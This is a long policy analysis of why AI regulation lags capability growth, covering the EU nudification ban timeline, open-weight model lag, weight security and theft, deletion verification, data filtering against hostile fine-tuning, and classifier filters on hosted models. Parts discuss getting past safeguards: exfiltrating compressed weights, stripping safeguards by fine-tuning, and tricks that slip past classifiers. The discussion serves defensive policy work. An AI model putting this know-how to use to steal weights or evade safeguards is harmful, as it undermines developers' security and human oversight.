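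Access to the company doesn't fully solve this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. That is a reasonable worry, but a regulator reading the published version has to take much of it on trust. Giving regulators a legal right to read the full text in confidence would remove this part of the delay.

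Weak tests can delay restrictions longer than secrecy can. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that measured time horizons on 291 hacking tasks. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million. Horizons in the study had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so an increase of that size would normally take about ten months. A regulator relying on the test with the smaller budget would unknowingly have been about ten months out of date.

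Testers also have limited time. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs. The runs should take a day, but software breaks and people have to check whether the model cheated, so an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR skips some models. Its list of results, last updated on 8 May 2026, had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, although in April AISI had recorded one of its largest jumps in hacking ability with that model. METR's tasks at the time were also too easy to reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

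### Why they learn late about breaches

Once a rule applies, the regulator knows what to look for, but it may still miss a breach because a company has falsified its log or somebody is running a forbidden model on a home computer. Better capability tests don't help much in either case. Chip counts and whistleblowers can expose the company, but probably not the person at home.

Some breaches are easy to detect. The EU's ban on nudification tools took effect on 2 December 2026, and a day later nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Accessibility alone doesn't prove an offence, since the authorities would have to examine what a site produces and what safeguards it has. But inspectors can find the most popular sites without inside information. If those sites are still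 online in spring 2027, the cause will be slow enforcement, which better detection wouldn't fix.

### How much models improve in the meantime

If ability doubles every *D* months, then over a total delay of *L* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*).

Each month added to *L* multiplies ability by a constant factor, so ability doubles over a delay of one doubling time and grows eightfold over a delay of three.

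*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest doubling time for the length of tasks that models can manage, which is 3.6 months. If the delay *L* is eleven months, that length grows by a factor of 2^(11/3.6), or about eight. If the best models could manage one-hour tasks when they first alarmed people, their successors would be managing eight-hour tasks by the time the rule applied.

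This is an illustration, not a forecast, because METR measures mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can score. Nobody has a comparable doubling time for toxin design. The rate has also changed over time, and hacking has its own rate. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

| What is doubling | Doubling time | Growth in eleven months |
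|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 8.3 times |
| Software tasks since 2023, METR, January 2026 | 4.3 months | 5.9 times |
| Hacking tasks since 2024, Lyptus | 5.7 months | 3.8 times |
| Hacking tasks since 2019, Lyptus | 9.8 months | 2.2 times |

Critics disagree about how far to trust METR's trend. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put growth over eleven months between about 7 and 10.5 times. Errors in the horizons themselves matter less here because the formula uses only the rate of growth.

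*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a more serious objection by comparing extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated. Real work is messier than a test with a clear answer, so a factor of eight on METR's tasks could mean a much smaller gain in office work. That factor is probably a better guide to hacking, where the attacker usually knows whether the attack has worked.

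A fixed threshold still applies after models exceed it, so a legislature doesn't have to redraft it. For example, a ban on models that can do one-hour hacking tasks also covers models that can do eight-hour ones. But companies will have built products on the stronger models during the delay, so the ban will prohibit far more than its drafters expected and face heavier lobbying. Safeguards that were adequate for the weaker models may also fail on the stronger ones.

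The formula also implies that a regulator that wants a rule in force before models reach some level of ability has to start work when they are at that level divided by 2^(*L*/*D*). With an eleven-month delay and METR's doubling time, the regulator has to start work on a rule for 40-hour hacking tasks when models can do tasks of about five hours and most people would see nothing to prohibit.

### The EU's eleven months

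The ban on nudification tools is useful here because most of its steps have exact dates. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* traces the push for the ban to the controversy over Grok in late 2025. Counting from the end of December, the ban took 336 days to apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)* lists the legislative steps. The last column shows how much ability would have grown at METR's rate if the EU had been legislating about hacking.

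| Stage | Dates | Days | Growth if ability doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversy to agreement on the text | 31 December to 7 May | 127 | 2.2 times |
| Agreement to adoption | 7 May to 29 June | 53 | 1.4 times |
| Adoption to entry into force | 29 June to 27 July | 28 | 1.2 times |
| Entry into force to application | 27 July to 2 December | 128 | 2.2 times |
| Total | | 336 | About 8 times |

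Political debate took up only the first 127 days of the delay. National governments settled their position on 13 March and the European Parliament on 26 March. A negotiating session on 28 April collapsed after about twelve hours over how to assess AI built into regulated products, an issue unrelated to nude images. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May.

The other 209 days, more than 60% of the total, came after the negotiators had agreed on what to ban. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records that ministers adopted it on 29 June. Companies then had until December to bring their systems into line. A grace period makes sense for the maker of a general image generator, who has to build and test filters, but much less for a site whose only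 purpose is to digitally undress people. The EU could have applied the ban to such sites on 27 July.

Even so, eleven months is fast for the EU. The AI Act's original prohibitions took almost four years, from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 until they began to apply in February 2025. This time, lawmakers could add the ban to a wider package that the Commission had already proposed on 19 November 2025.

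The eleven months count only from the public outcry, and the capability is much older. In 2019 a developer released DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of clothed women into nudes. The developer withdrew it within days of press coverage, but copies kept circulating. Measured from that release, the delay was about seven and a half years. Detection lag explains almost none of it, because newspapers reported the capability at once and legislators knew about it but had other priorities.

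### When open-weight models catch up first

How much a delay matters depends largely on how soon anyone can download a model with the capability. Until then, a regulator can restrict the capability by dealing with a few companies, but once the model can be downloaded, it also has to deal with everyone who has a copy.

The best open-weight model is currently about three months behind publicly available closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Several earlier flagship open-weight models were two to six months behind at launch.

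The gap is wider for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In the summer, AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier models. These figures may be a little low. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

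Suppose that a worrying hacking ability had appeared in a closed model at the end of December 2025, and the EU had banned it on the same timetable as nudification tools. If open-weight models lagged by six to seven months, one would have matched the ability in July 2026, around the time the law entered into force. With the three-month lag that Raschka found for models in general, a match would have come in early April, before negotiators had agreed on a text. In both cases the ban would not have applied until December 2026, months after the weights became public.

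If open-weight models trail closed ones by *G* months and improve as fast, the best downloadable model will exceed the original level of concern by a factor of 2^((*L* − *G*)/*D*) when the rule takes effect. With a delay *L* of eleven months and METR's doubling time for *D*, the factor is about 2.4 for a gap of six and a half months and 4.7 for a gap of three. The hardware needed to run a model of a given capability also gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less. By the end of an eleven-month delay, some of the people the rule is meant to stop may be able to run such a model at home.

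Restricting the newest closed models still keeps attackers several months behind the best available ability, and defenders can use those months to repair their software. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* therefore goes too far in concluding from the narrowing gap that arguing over access to a closed hacking model is pointless. But defenders also have to get their fixes to users quickly. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already published but had not yet reached users.

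A late rule can still stop companies from selling a service built on an open-weight model, but it can't recall the copies, which is why AISI describes the danger as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. So a regulator that wants to restrict hacking ability while only a few companies have it must keep the total delay under six months, and under four to be safe. The EU took nearly seven months even after its negotiators had agreed on the text.

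### Ways to shorten the delay

**Notice before release** is a direct way to shorten the detection lag. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary way for developers to work with the government before deploying a model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A month's notice would reduce the growth in the EU example only from about eightfold to about sevenfold. Notice is valuable mainly because the regulator would learn of the capability while the weights are still in one place, provided that it can act on the information. A compulsory version could require developers to notify the regulator when their own tests show a listed capability, and to wait a fixed time before publishing the weights.

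Deadlines for reporting incidents help less than their prominence in state laws suggests. New York's 72-hour deadline is 12 days shorter than California's 15-day one, and at METR's rate, AI ability grows by about 8% in that time. Both deadlines also apply only after something has gone wrong. They are better suited to breaches and accidents, where a victim may be losing data every day.

Delegated powers save the most time, because officials can change a list without a new law. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can add an entry to the list of high-risk uses unless Parliament or the national governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. But the Commission can only review the prohibitions in Article 5 each year and propose changes. If it could draft a prohibition in two months and wait three for objections, ability would grow about 2.6 times during the delay instead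 of eight.

Legislators have good reason to keep the power to ban AI capabilities, since a ban can destroy a business and delegating the power would let officials decide what is illegal. Delegating a narrower power would address most of this concern. The legislature could name the dangers itself, such as help with nerve agents, and let officials add only measured thresholds for them, so that officials could not ban a chatbot for its political views.

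**Interim entries** are temporary listings that apply while officials work on a permanent rule. American export law uses category 0Y521 for this purpose. It covers items that no other entry describes but that would give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that the government wants to control for foreign policy reasons. Exporters need a licence to send these items to almost every country. A listing lapses after a year unless the government renews it or moves the item to a permanent entry. In January 2020 the Commerce Department used the category for software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images.

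Mayer Brown suggests that the department could list AI models there once it has identified the technical parameters that worry it. The department can move much faster, as its order against Anthropic three days after a launch showed, but that order was a letter to one company. Every developer would know the limit from a published entry. An entry would take longer because somebody would first have to define the limit, and it would restrict only exports, so a developer could still build the model in the United States.

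Domestic drug law allows temporary restrictions. British ministers can ban a new drug immediately for up to a year, but Parliament must approve the order within 40 sitting days. They first did so in April 2012 with methoxetamine, a substitute for ketamine, and a permanent ban followed in February 2013. The US Attorney General can add a drug to the controlled list for two years after 30 days' notice, with a possible one-year extension. A regulator with a similar power over AI could easily act within the six-month gap for hacking.

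An expiry date makes these powers easier to accept, because a mistaken restriction lapses unless somebody defends it. The date has to leave enough time to pass a permanent rule. If legislation takes eleven months even when a suitable bill is already moving, a six-month entry would lapse too early and a one-year entry would barely last. Repeated extensions can also defeat the purpose of an expiry date. In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily listed a whole class of fentanyl-like substances, and Congress kept extending the listing until it made the ban permanent in July 2025. A better design would require fresh test results for each renewal. At METR's rate, models improve about tenfold in a year, so the old results would be a poor guide to the models then on sale.

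### The cost of a false alarm

Faster procedures will produce more mistakes. OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to generate deceptive text. It released the full version in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm because OpenAI could end it at any time and hardly anyone depended on the model. Mistakenly restricting a leading model in 2026 would do more harm because it would interrupt work at thousands of companies.

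Suppose the regulator thinks there is a probability *p* that a reported capability is real. Restricting the model costs *F* if the alarm is false, and waiting causes additional harm *W* if it is true. The regulator should act when *p* × *W* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *W*).

Suppose a three-month restriction would waste $200 million if the capability proved harmless, and waiting would cause $4 billion of harm if it proved dangerous. The regulator should then restrict the capability once the probability that it is dangerous reaches about 5%. If waiting would cause only $400 million of harm, the threshold rises to 33%.

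Neither *F* nor *W* is easy to estimate. For a hacking model, *F* includes the attacks that hospitals and banks would have prevented if they had kept access to the model. *W* is the harm that a restriction would prevent, so it shrinks once attackers can download an equally capable model. A regulator that hasn't acted before open-weight models catch up therefore needs stronger evidence to restrict a hosted model, even though the danger has grown.

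A short wait can also be worth the added risk if it yields information. At METR's rate, ability would grow by about 9% during two more weeks of testing, and the tests might show that the alarm came from a faulty test. For a hosted model, the regulator can usually wait those two weeks, since the company can still withdraw access afterwards. If the developer is about to publish the weights, the regulator should order it to hold them back first and do the testing during the delay.

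## Enforcing limits on model weights

An order to hold back a model's weights works only while the developer has every copy. Once other people have copies, the regulator has to deal with each of those people, and it usually doesn't know who they are.

### Why weights are hard to control

The weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, according to Barnett. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which many offices have, can send it in a little over two hours. Every copy works as well as the original. The owner still has the original after it is copied and may never learn that the copying happened.

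Running a model takes far less equipment than training it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Someone with an illegal copy could therefore run it on a server or two in an office basement.

### Where a rule can act

A regulator can intervene before training, before release, at the companies that host the weights, or at the chips that run the model.

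| Point of control | Who must obey | What a regulator can check | What remains possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Developers and owners of large data centres | Chip counts and training logs | Training on hidden or scattered chips |
| Before release | The developer | Test results, including tests after further training | Theft, and use inside the company |
| Hosting | Download sites and cloud companies | Whether they offer a listed file | Private, renamed or altered copies, and foreign sites |
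| Chips that run the model | Everyone with suitable chips | Work done in monitored data centres | Running the model anywhere else |

Stopping the training run is the most reliable option, because it leaves no weights to copy. Barnett describes a scheme, based on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in which governments would enforce a limit on training by moving all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. People could keep running existing models, provided none was catastrophically dangerous. The scheme is weakest against distributed training, in which many small sites share one training run over the internet. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but Barnett accepts that a competent group might avoid detection.

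Before a model is released, only the developer has to comply with limits on its weights, and the regulator can demand test results while the weights are still in one place. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI tried this in 2025 before releasing its gpt-oss models, when it fine-tuned one of them for biology and hacking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists realistic tests of this kind among the unsolved problems.

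A download site can block a listed file by checking its hash, but fine-tuning the model changes the hash. In a November report on Chinese models, written with the House's China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that people can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Takedowns still have some value, since casual users tend to go to the most convenient site. When LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta had GitHub remove a tool for downloading it, but the weights kept circulating elsewhere.

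Controlling the chips that run a model is the last resort. Governments would have to detect forbidden work, such as weapons design, or check that chips run only approved models. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult because inspectors would need to know about every running copy. They see more promise in keeping the weights inside one data centre with strong security and close monitoring. This could work for a model that nobody has released or stolen. Barnett cites a RAND report that explores high-altitude electromagnetic pulses as a countermeasure against a dangerous model that spreads by itself, but notes that shielded data centres might survive them.

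### Can a developer prove that it deleted a model?

Barnett argues that if a developer finds a banned capability in a new model and deletes every copy of the weights, it might still be unable to prove this to another government. Weights are easy to copy, and ordinary training creates many copies because developers spread the model across many chips and save it repeatedly. Tamper-proof logs would not be enough to prove deletion, since somebody might extract the weights by measuring the hardware from outside, which would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. Barnett therefore calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that governments should prevent such models from being trained.

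Copying is as easy as Barnett says. The point about training copies describes current practice, but a developer could change that practice by keeping every saved version inside one sealed site from the first day. Deleting the weights would then mean destroying that site's drives in front of witnesses. The claim about extracting weights from hardware has the least support. Barnett cites a 2022 paper by Joud and colleagues, who worked on a microcontroller, the kind of small chip found in household appliances. Recovering a terabyte from a data centre this way would take far more work.

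Employees seem a more likely source of hidden copies. Suppose 200 people could have copied the weights, and each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so. The probability that at least one did is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. If only ten people had access, it would be about 1%. Nobody knows the true chance for each person, but before training starts the developer can limit how many people will get access, which it can't do retrospectively.

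When inspectors checked South Africa's claim to have dismantled its six nuclear bombs, they could compare the enriched uranium that the country's plants should have produced with the amount that remained. A hidden bomb would have shown up as missing uranium. This method can't detect a hidden copy of a model's weights, because copying a file uses up no material that inspectors could find missing.

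Barnett's conclusion is right for rival governments, which will want near certainty, and for any model trained before its developer secured the site. It is weaker for domestic law, because courts can act on less than certainty. The US Federal Trade Commission already orders companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data. In 2021 it required the photo app Everalbum to delete such models and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. An executive who lies under oath risks prosecution, and a whistleblower may expose the lie.

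A deletion order for a dangerous model should require more than the developer's signed assurance. The developer could also hand over its access logs, identify everyone who could have copied the weights, and accept monitoring of its computers for several years. Barnett regards such monitoring as the minimum once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, and warns that somebody may have taken a copy before the monitoring began.

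### Theft

Even if a developer never publishes its model weights, a thief could steal and publish them. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical equipment that holds it. California's SB 53 leaves large developers to write their own security plans. Neither law specifies what kind of attacker a developer must be able to stop.

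Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must set a security goal that covers outside criminals and disloyal staff. They must also report a serious breach, including theft of weights, within five days of learning about it. California's narrower rule doesn't require developers to report a theft until it has hurt somebody, by which time the thief may have had the weights for months.

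The code's security duties end when a developer publishes a model's weights. They also don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This is logical, since few people would steal a model worse than one they can get for free. But it means a single powerful open-weight release, from any country, could remove the duties for every closed model it outperforms.

The best-known security scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo and colleagues wrote for the research institute RAND in 2024. It has five levels, defined by the attackers a developer can stop:

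- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professionals looking for an easy target.
- Level 3: criminal gangs and insiders.
- Level 4: routine operations by the most capable state agencies.
- Level 5: those agencies' highest-priority operations.

The report identified 38 ways to steal weights. It recommended keeping all copies on a few closely guarded systems and giving fewer people access. It predicted that companies would need government help to reach Level 5.

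Model weights are large, so limiting outgoing data can slow their theft. If all the outgoing connections from a secure site carry ten megabits a second in total, sending a terabyte takes more than nine days. The same connections can deliver roughly 300,000 tokens of text a second to customers, so the service can keep running. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data in May 2025 as part of its protections for Claude Opus 4. If a thief first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, the transfer would take a little over two days, so the limit is useful mainly if somebody is watching for unusual traffic.

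Legislators could write RAND's security levels into law. A model approaching a prohibited capability might need Level 3 security, and a laboratory holding a prohibited model under an exemption might need Level 4. An inspector could test compliance by hiring a team to try to steal a dummy file the same size as the model's weights.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

If a developer removes a capability from a model, people who steal or download the weights don't get that capability. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to remove hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it in November. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot had seen the model's ability to exploit software flaws rise steadily during the later stages of training. The ability, which nobody had set out to teach, came from security material in the general training data and security tasks in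 reinforcement learning, so Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts, using an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code chosen by the attacker. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

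Without filtering, further training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. Filtering reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth. A legal limit of 60% would prohibit both the filtered and unfiltered versions. A limit of 85% would prohibit only the unfiltered one, although the two would be almost equally useful to a criminal.

The effect may be small partly because Moonshot made its cuts late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so the cuts could not affect what K3 had already learned. K3 was already good at hacking for an open model. NIST, the US standards institute, measured it at 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June. Hacking is also unusually hard to filter out, because exploits are code and the model needs to write code.

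*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot applied this principle by checking that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This gives defenders a little time, but it sets no fixed limit, because whenever an American company releases a better hacking model, the principle allows Moonshot to publish a better one too.

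### Safeguards meant to survive further training

Safeguards on open-weight models must survive fine-tuning by anyone who downloads the weights. Researchers call this tamper resistance and usually measure it by how much further training it takes to restore the missing ability. Methods that make a finished model "unlearn" something do badly on this measure. According to the Singapore Consensus, the best of them withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights.

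Filtering data before training has worked better than adding safeguards afterward. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites an experiment on a language model with 6.9 billion weights. Its developers had used a list of blocked terms to help remove dangerous material from the training data, and the model was ten times as resistant to hostile fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents can also throw away good data. Filtering individual tokens can reduce this loss.

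Filtering has also worked on specialised biology models, which developers typically release with open weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models with between 35 million and 3 billion weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins. The effect was greater in the larger models, which is encouraging because the most capable models are usually large.

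*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further and trained a model to be bad at a subject, using medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. During ordinary training on filtered text, the researchers repeatedly adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. To restore the knowledge in a model with one billion weights, an attacker would need more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. The model also lost some of its other knowledge, though this trade-off improved as models got larger.

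These multiples are easier to judge in dollars. The House committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from a leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars. If the cost is $3,000 and filtering raises it tenfold, an attacker needs $30,000, which would deter a teenager but not a ransomware gang. Another twentyfold increase would bring it to $600,000 and exclude many gangs as well. The experiments used much smaller models and different subjects, so the real multiples could be quite different.

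A more basic doubt is whether filtering itself makes models resistant to retraining. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reproduced the apparent resistance of filtered models in an unfiltered one by changing how the model's calculations are expressed in its weights, without removing any knowledge. The paper concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance after accounting for this effect. Glarou and Jaggi also measure resistance by the amount of retraining needed, so their result may be open to the same objection. Until researchers settle this, a regulator shouldn't accept "we filtered the data" as proof that a capability has been permanently removed.

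The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for example through a search tool. Even a model that has never read about a toxin may be able to follow a paper on it. Researchers also don't know which training material produces which capability, so the framework recommends combining filtering with other defences.

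Another approach would keep a dangerous skill in a separable part of the model, so that the developer could publish the rest. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) studies such methods for dual-use capabilities. If these methods work in the largest models, a developer could sell the complete model to approved security firms and give everyone else the weights without the part that contains hacking skills.

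For now, regulators would do better to judge the finished model than the method used to remove the dangerous capability. A law could require an independent team to spend a fixed sum, perhaps $100,000, trying to restore the capability before release. If the model crossed the capability threshold during this test, the developer could not publish the weights. The sum should exceed what the expected attackers could afford, so the regulator would have to raise it if the danger came from states.

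### The argument over open weights

A rule like this would meet organised opposition. On 24 July 2026 a group of companies published a letter defending open weights. An early copy, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signatories, and the later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 200, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the campaign was a response to Kimi K3, whose performance approached that of the leading American models.

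The letter argues that open weights let hospitals, universities and small firms use advanced AI without paying frontier prices or depending on one supplier. It concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that altered versions are hard to trace, but it opposes a ban because attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability. It also warns that a few closed models would create single points of failure, and that outsiders could not properly inspect those models.

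Anthropic did not sign. In a statement the company published that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

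Amodei and the signatories disagree most about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's argument is strongest for software. A hospital can use an open model to search its code for flaws, and a repair can reach thousands of computers in a day. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences take years to produce and distribute. The letter contains no answer to this. Its claim that wide access favours defenders may hold for hacking but not for pandemics, and a prohibited list can treat the two differently.

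Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) presents the Hugging Face incident as a live test of Amodei's warning that nobody can revoke or update released weights. The law firm Mishcon de Reya instead takes it as evidence against relying on closed models, since open weights played no part in the attack. The firm is right about the cause, but OpenAI could stop its agents and change the model afterwards, which it could not have done with copies on other people's computers.

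Both camps also have commercial motives. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free rivals threaten that business. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on free models. A regulator should be wary of either side's unsupported claims about who benefits, although a commercial motive does not make an argument wrong.

Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing is the most practical of these ideas, though the statement leaves out the hardest part, which is what to do when an open-weight model fails. The developer of a closed model that fails can add safeguards and monitor customers, but if the model is open-weight and the developer can't make the safeguards last, the only effective remedy is to forbid publication. Compulsory testing would then amount to a ban on the open release of that model. This is easier to defend than a general ban on open weights, because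 the developer can see the evidence and challenge it.

According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the US government's voluntary framework for reviewing closed models before release explicitly does not restrict open models that developers have already released. The EU's AI Act excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, unless their models belong to the most advanced class.

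The American choice avoids burdening small developers, but the framework oddly leaves out models that nobody can withdraw, even though officials can review hosted models, which their owners could withdraw at any time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few companies dominating closed AI than of Chinese competition.

### Weights published abroad

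The House committees' report of 20 November focuses on American companies that use Chinese models. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report's main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen compare the trend with the spread of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment, and the chairmen expect AI models to be even harder to find and replace.

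A national ban could change what companies like Airbnb do. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that an Airbnb assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen models handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. If Congress banned Qwen, Airbnb would have to replace it, and American cloud companies would stop offering it. The government could enforce the ban because these companies have offices and lawyers and would lose a lot by breaking the law.

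However, the ban would have to cover use as well as trade. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report found that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one, so a rule against such dealings would not have affected them. Officials would also need to know which model a product is built on. The committees call for this under the heading "Know What Is Running", and it is probably their most useful idea for enforcement. For example, a company that sells software to hospitals could be required to declare the model it started from, with penalties for a false answer.

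A ban would do very little to stop criminals. The House report cites a series of break-ins at South Korean banks this autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule on software licences will not deter someone prepared to rob a bank. Amodei makes the same point about American restrictions, arguing that people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The Next Web notes that Anthropic used a similar argument in June against an export order on its own models.

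Blacklisting the developer doesn't solve this either. Zhipu (Z.ai) is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. Yet anyone can download its newest model, which the House report describes as able to build complete exploits at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview.

The United States has tried to control a published file before. In 1991, when US export law treated strong encryption as a weapon, people began sharing Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP over the internet. Federal investigators investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case without charges in 1996, when PGP was already in use around the world.

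Congress is also considering legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes. This could reduce dependence on China and the danger of hidden flaws in Chinese models. It would not reduce the danger of misuse in hacking or biology, because a criminal can download an American model just as easily.

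The country where the developer works has much more power, since it can act before publication. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting tools that use AI to find software flaws. The draft was still open for comment when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export and cover general models with these capabilities, China could stop a release that the United States could only protest. If they cover only purpose-built hacking tools, a model like K3.1 Pro would remain legal to publish, even though it solves 81% of Moonshot's exploit tasks.

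## Controlling who may use a hosted model

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can still decide who uses the model. In June 2026 the US government tried to use this control by barring foreigners from two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone.

### What a developer can control

An ordinary chatbot account requires little more than an email address and a payment card, so the developer knows almost nothing about the account holder. A stricter identity check might require a passport, or a firm's registration papers and the names of the staff who will use the model. Even then, the developer learns only about the account holder. A software firm may pass thousands of its own customers' requests through one account without the developer learning who those customers are.

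Once a company knows who its customers are, it can give them different levels of access. OpenAI, for example, gives approved security firms GPT-5.6-Cyber, which answers most of the hacking requests that the general model refuses.

Everyone else gets a model behind filters. Anthropic's filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. Because of this "safety margin", a trick that gets slightly past the filters usually gives access only to routine defensive work, not dangerous material.

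Filters raise too many false alarms to justify closing accounts automatically. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter stops 99% of those but also 5% of the innocent ones. In a million sessions, it would stop 99 malicious sessions and about 50,000 innocent ones, so only about one alarm in 500 would be genuine. The 5% is a realistic upper limit, since ForkLog reports that the filters on Claude Fable 5 trigger in less than 5% of sessions. The response to an alarm therefore has to be mild. Fable 5 passes the blocked request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user.

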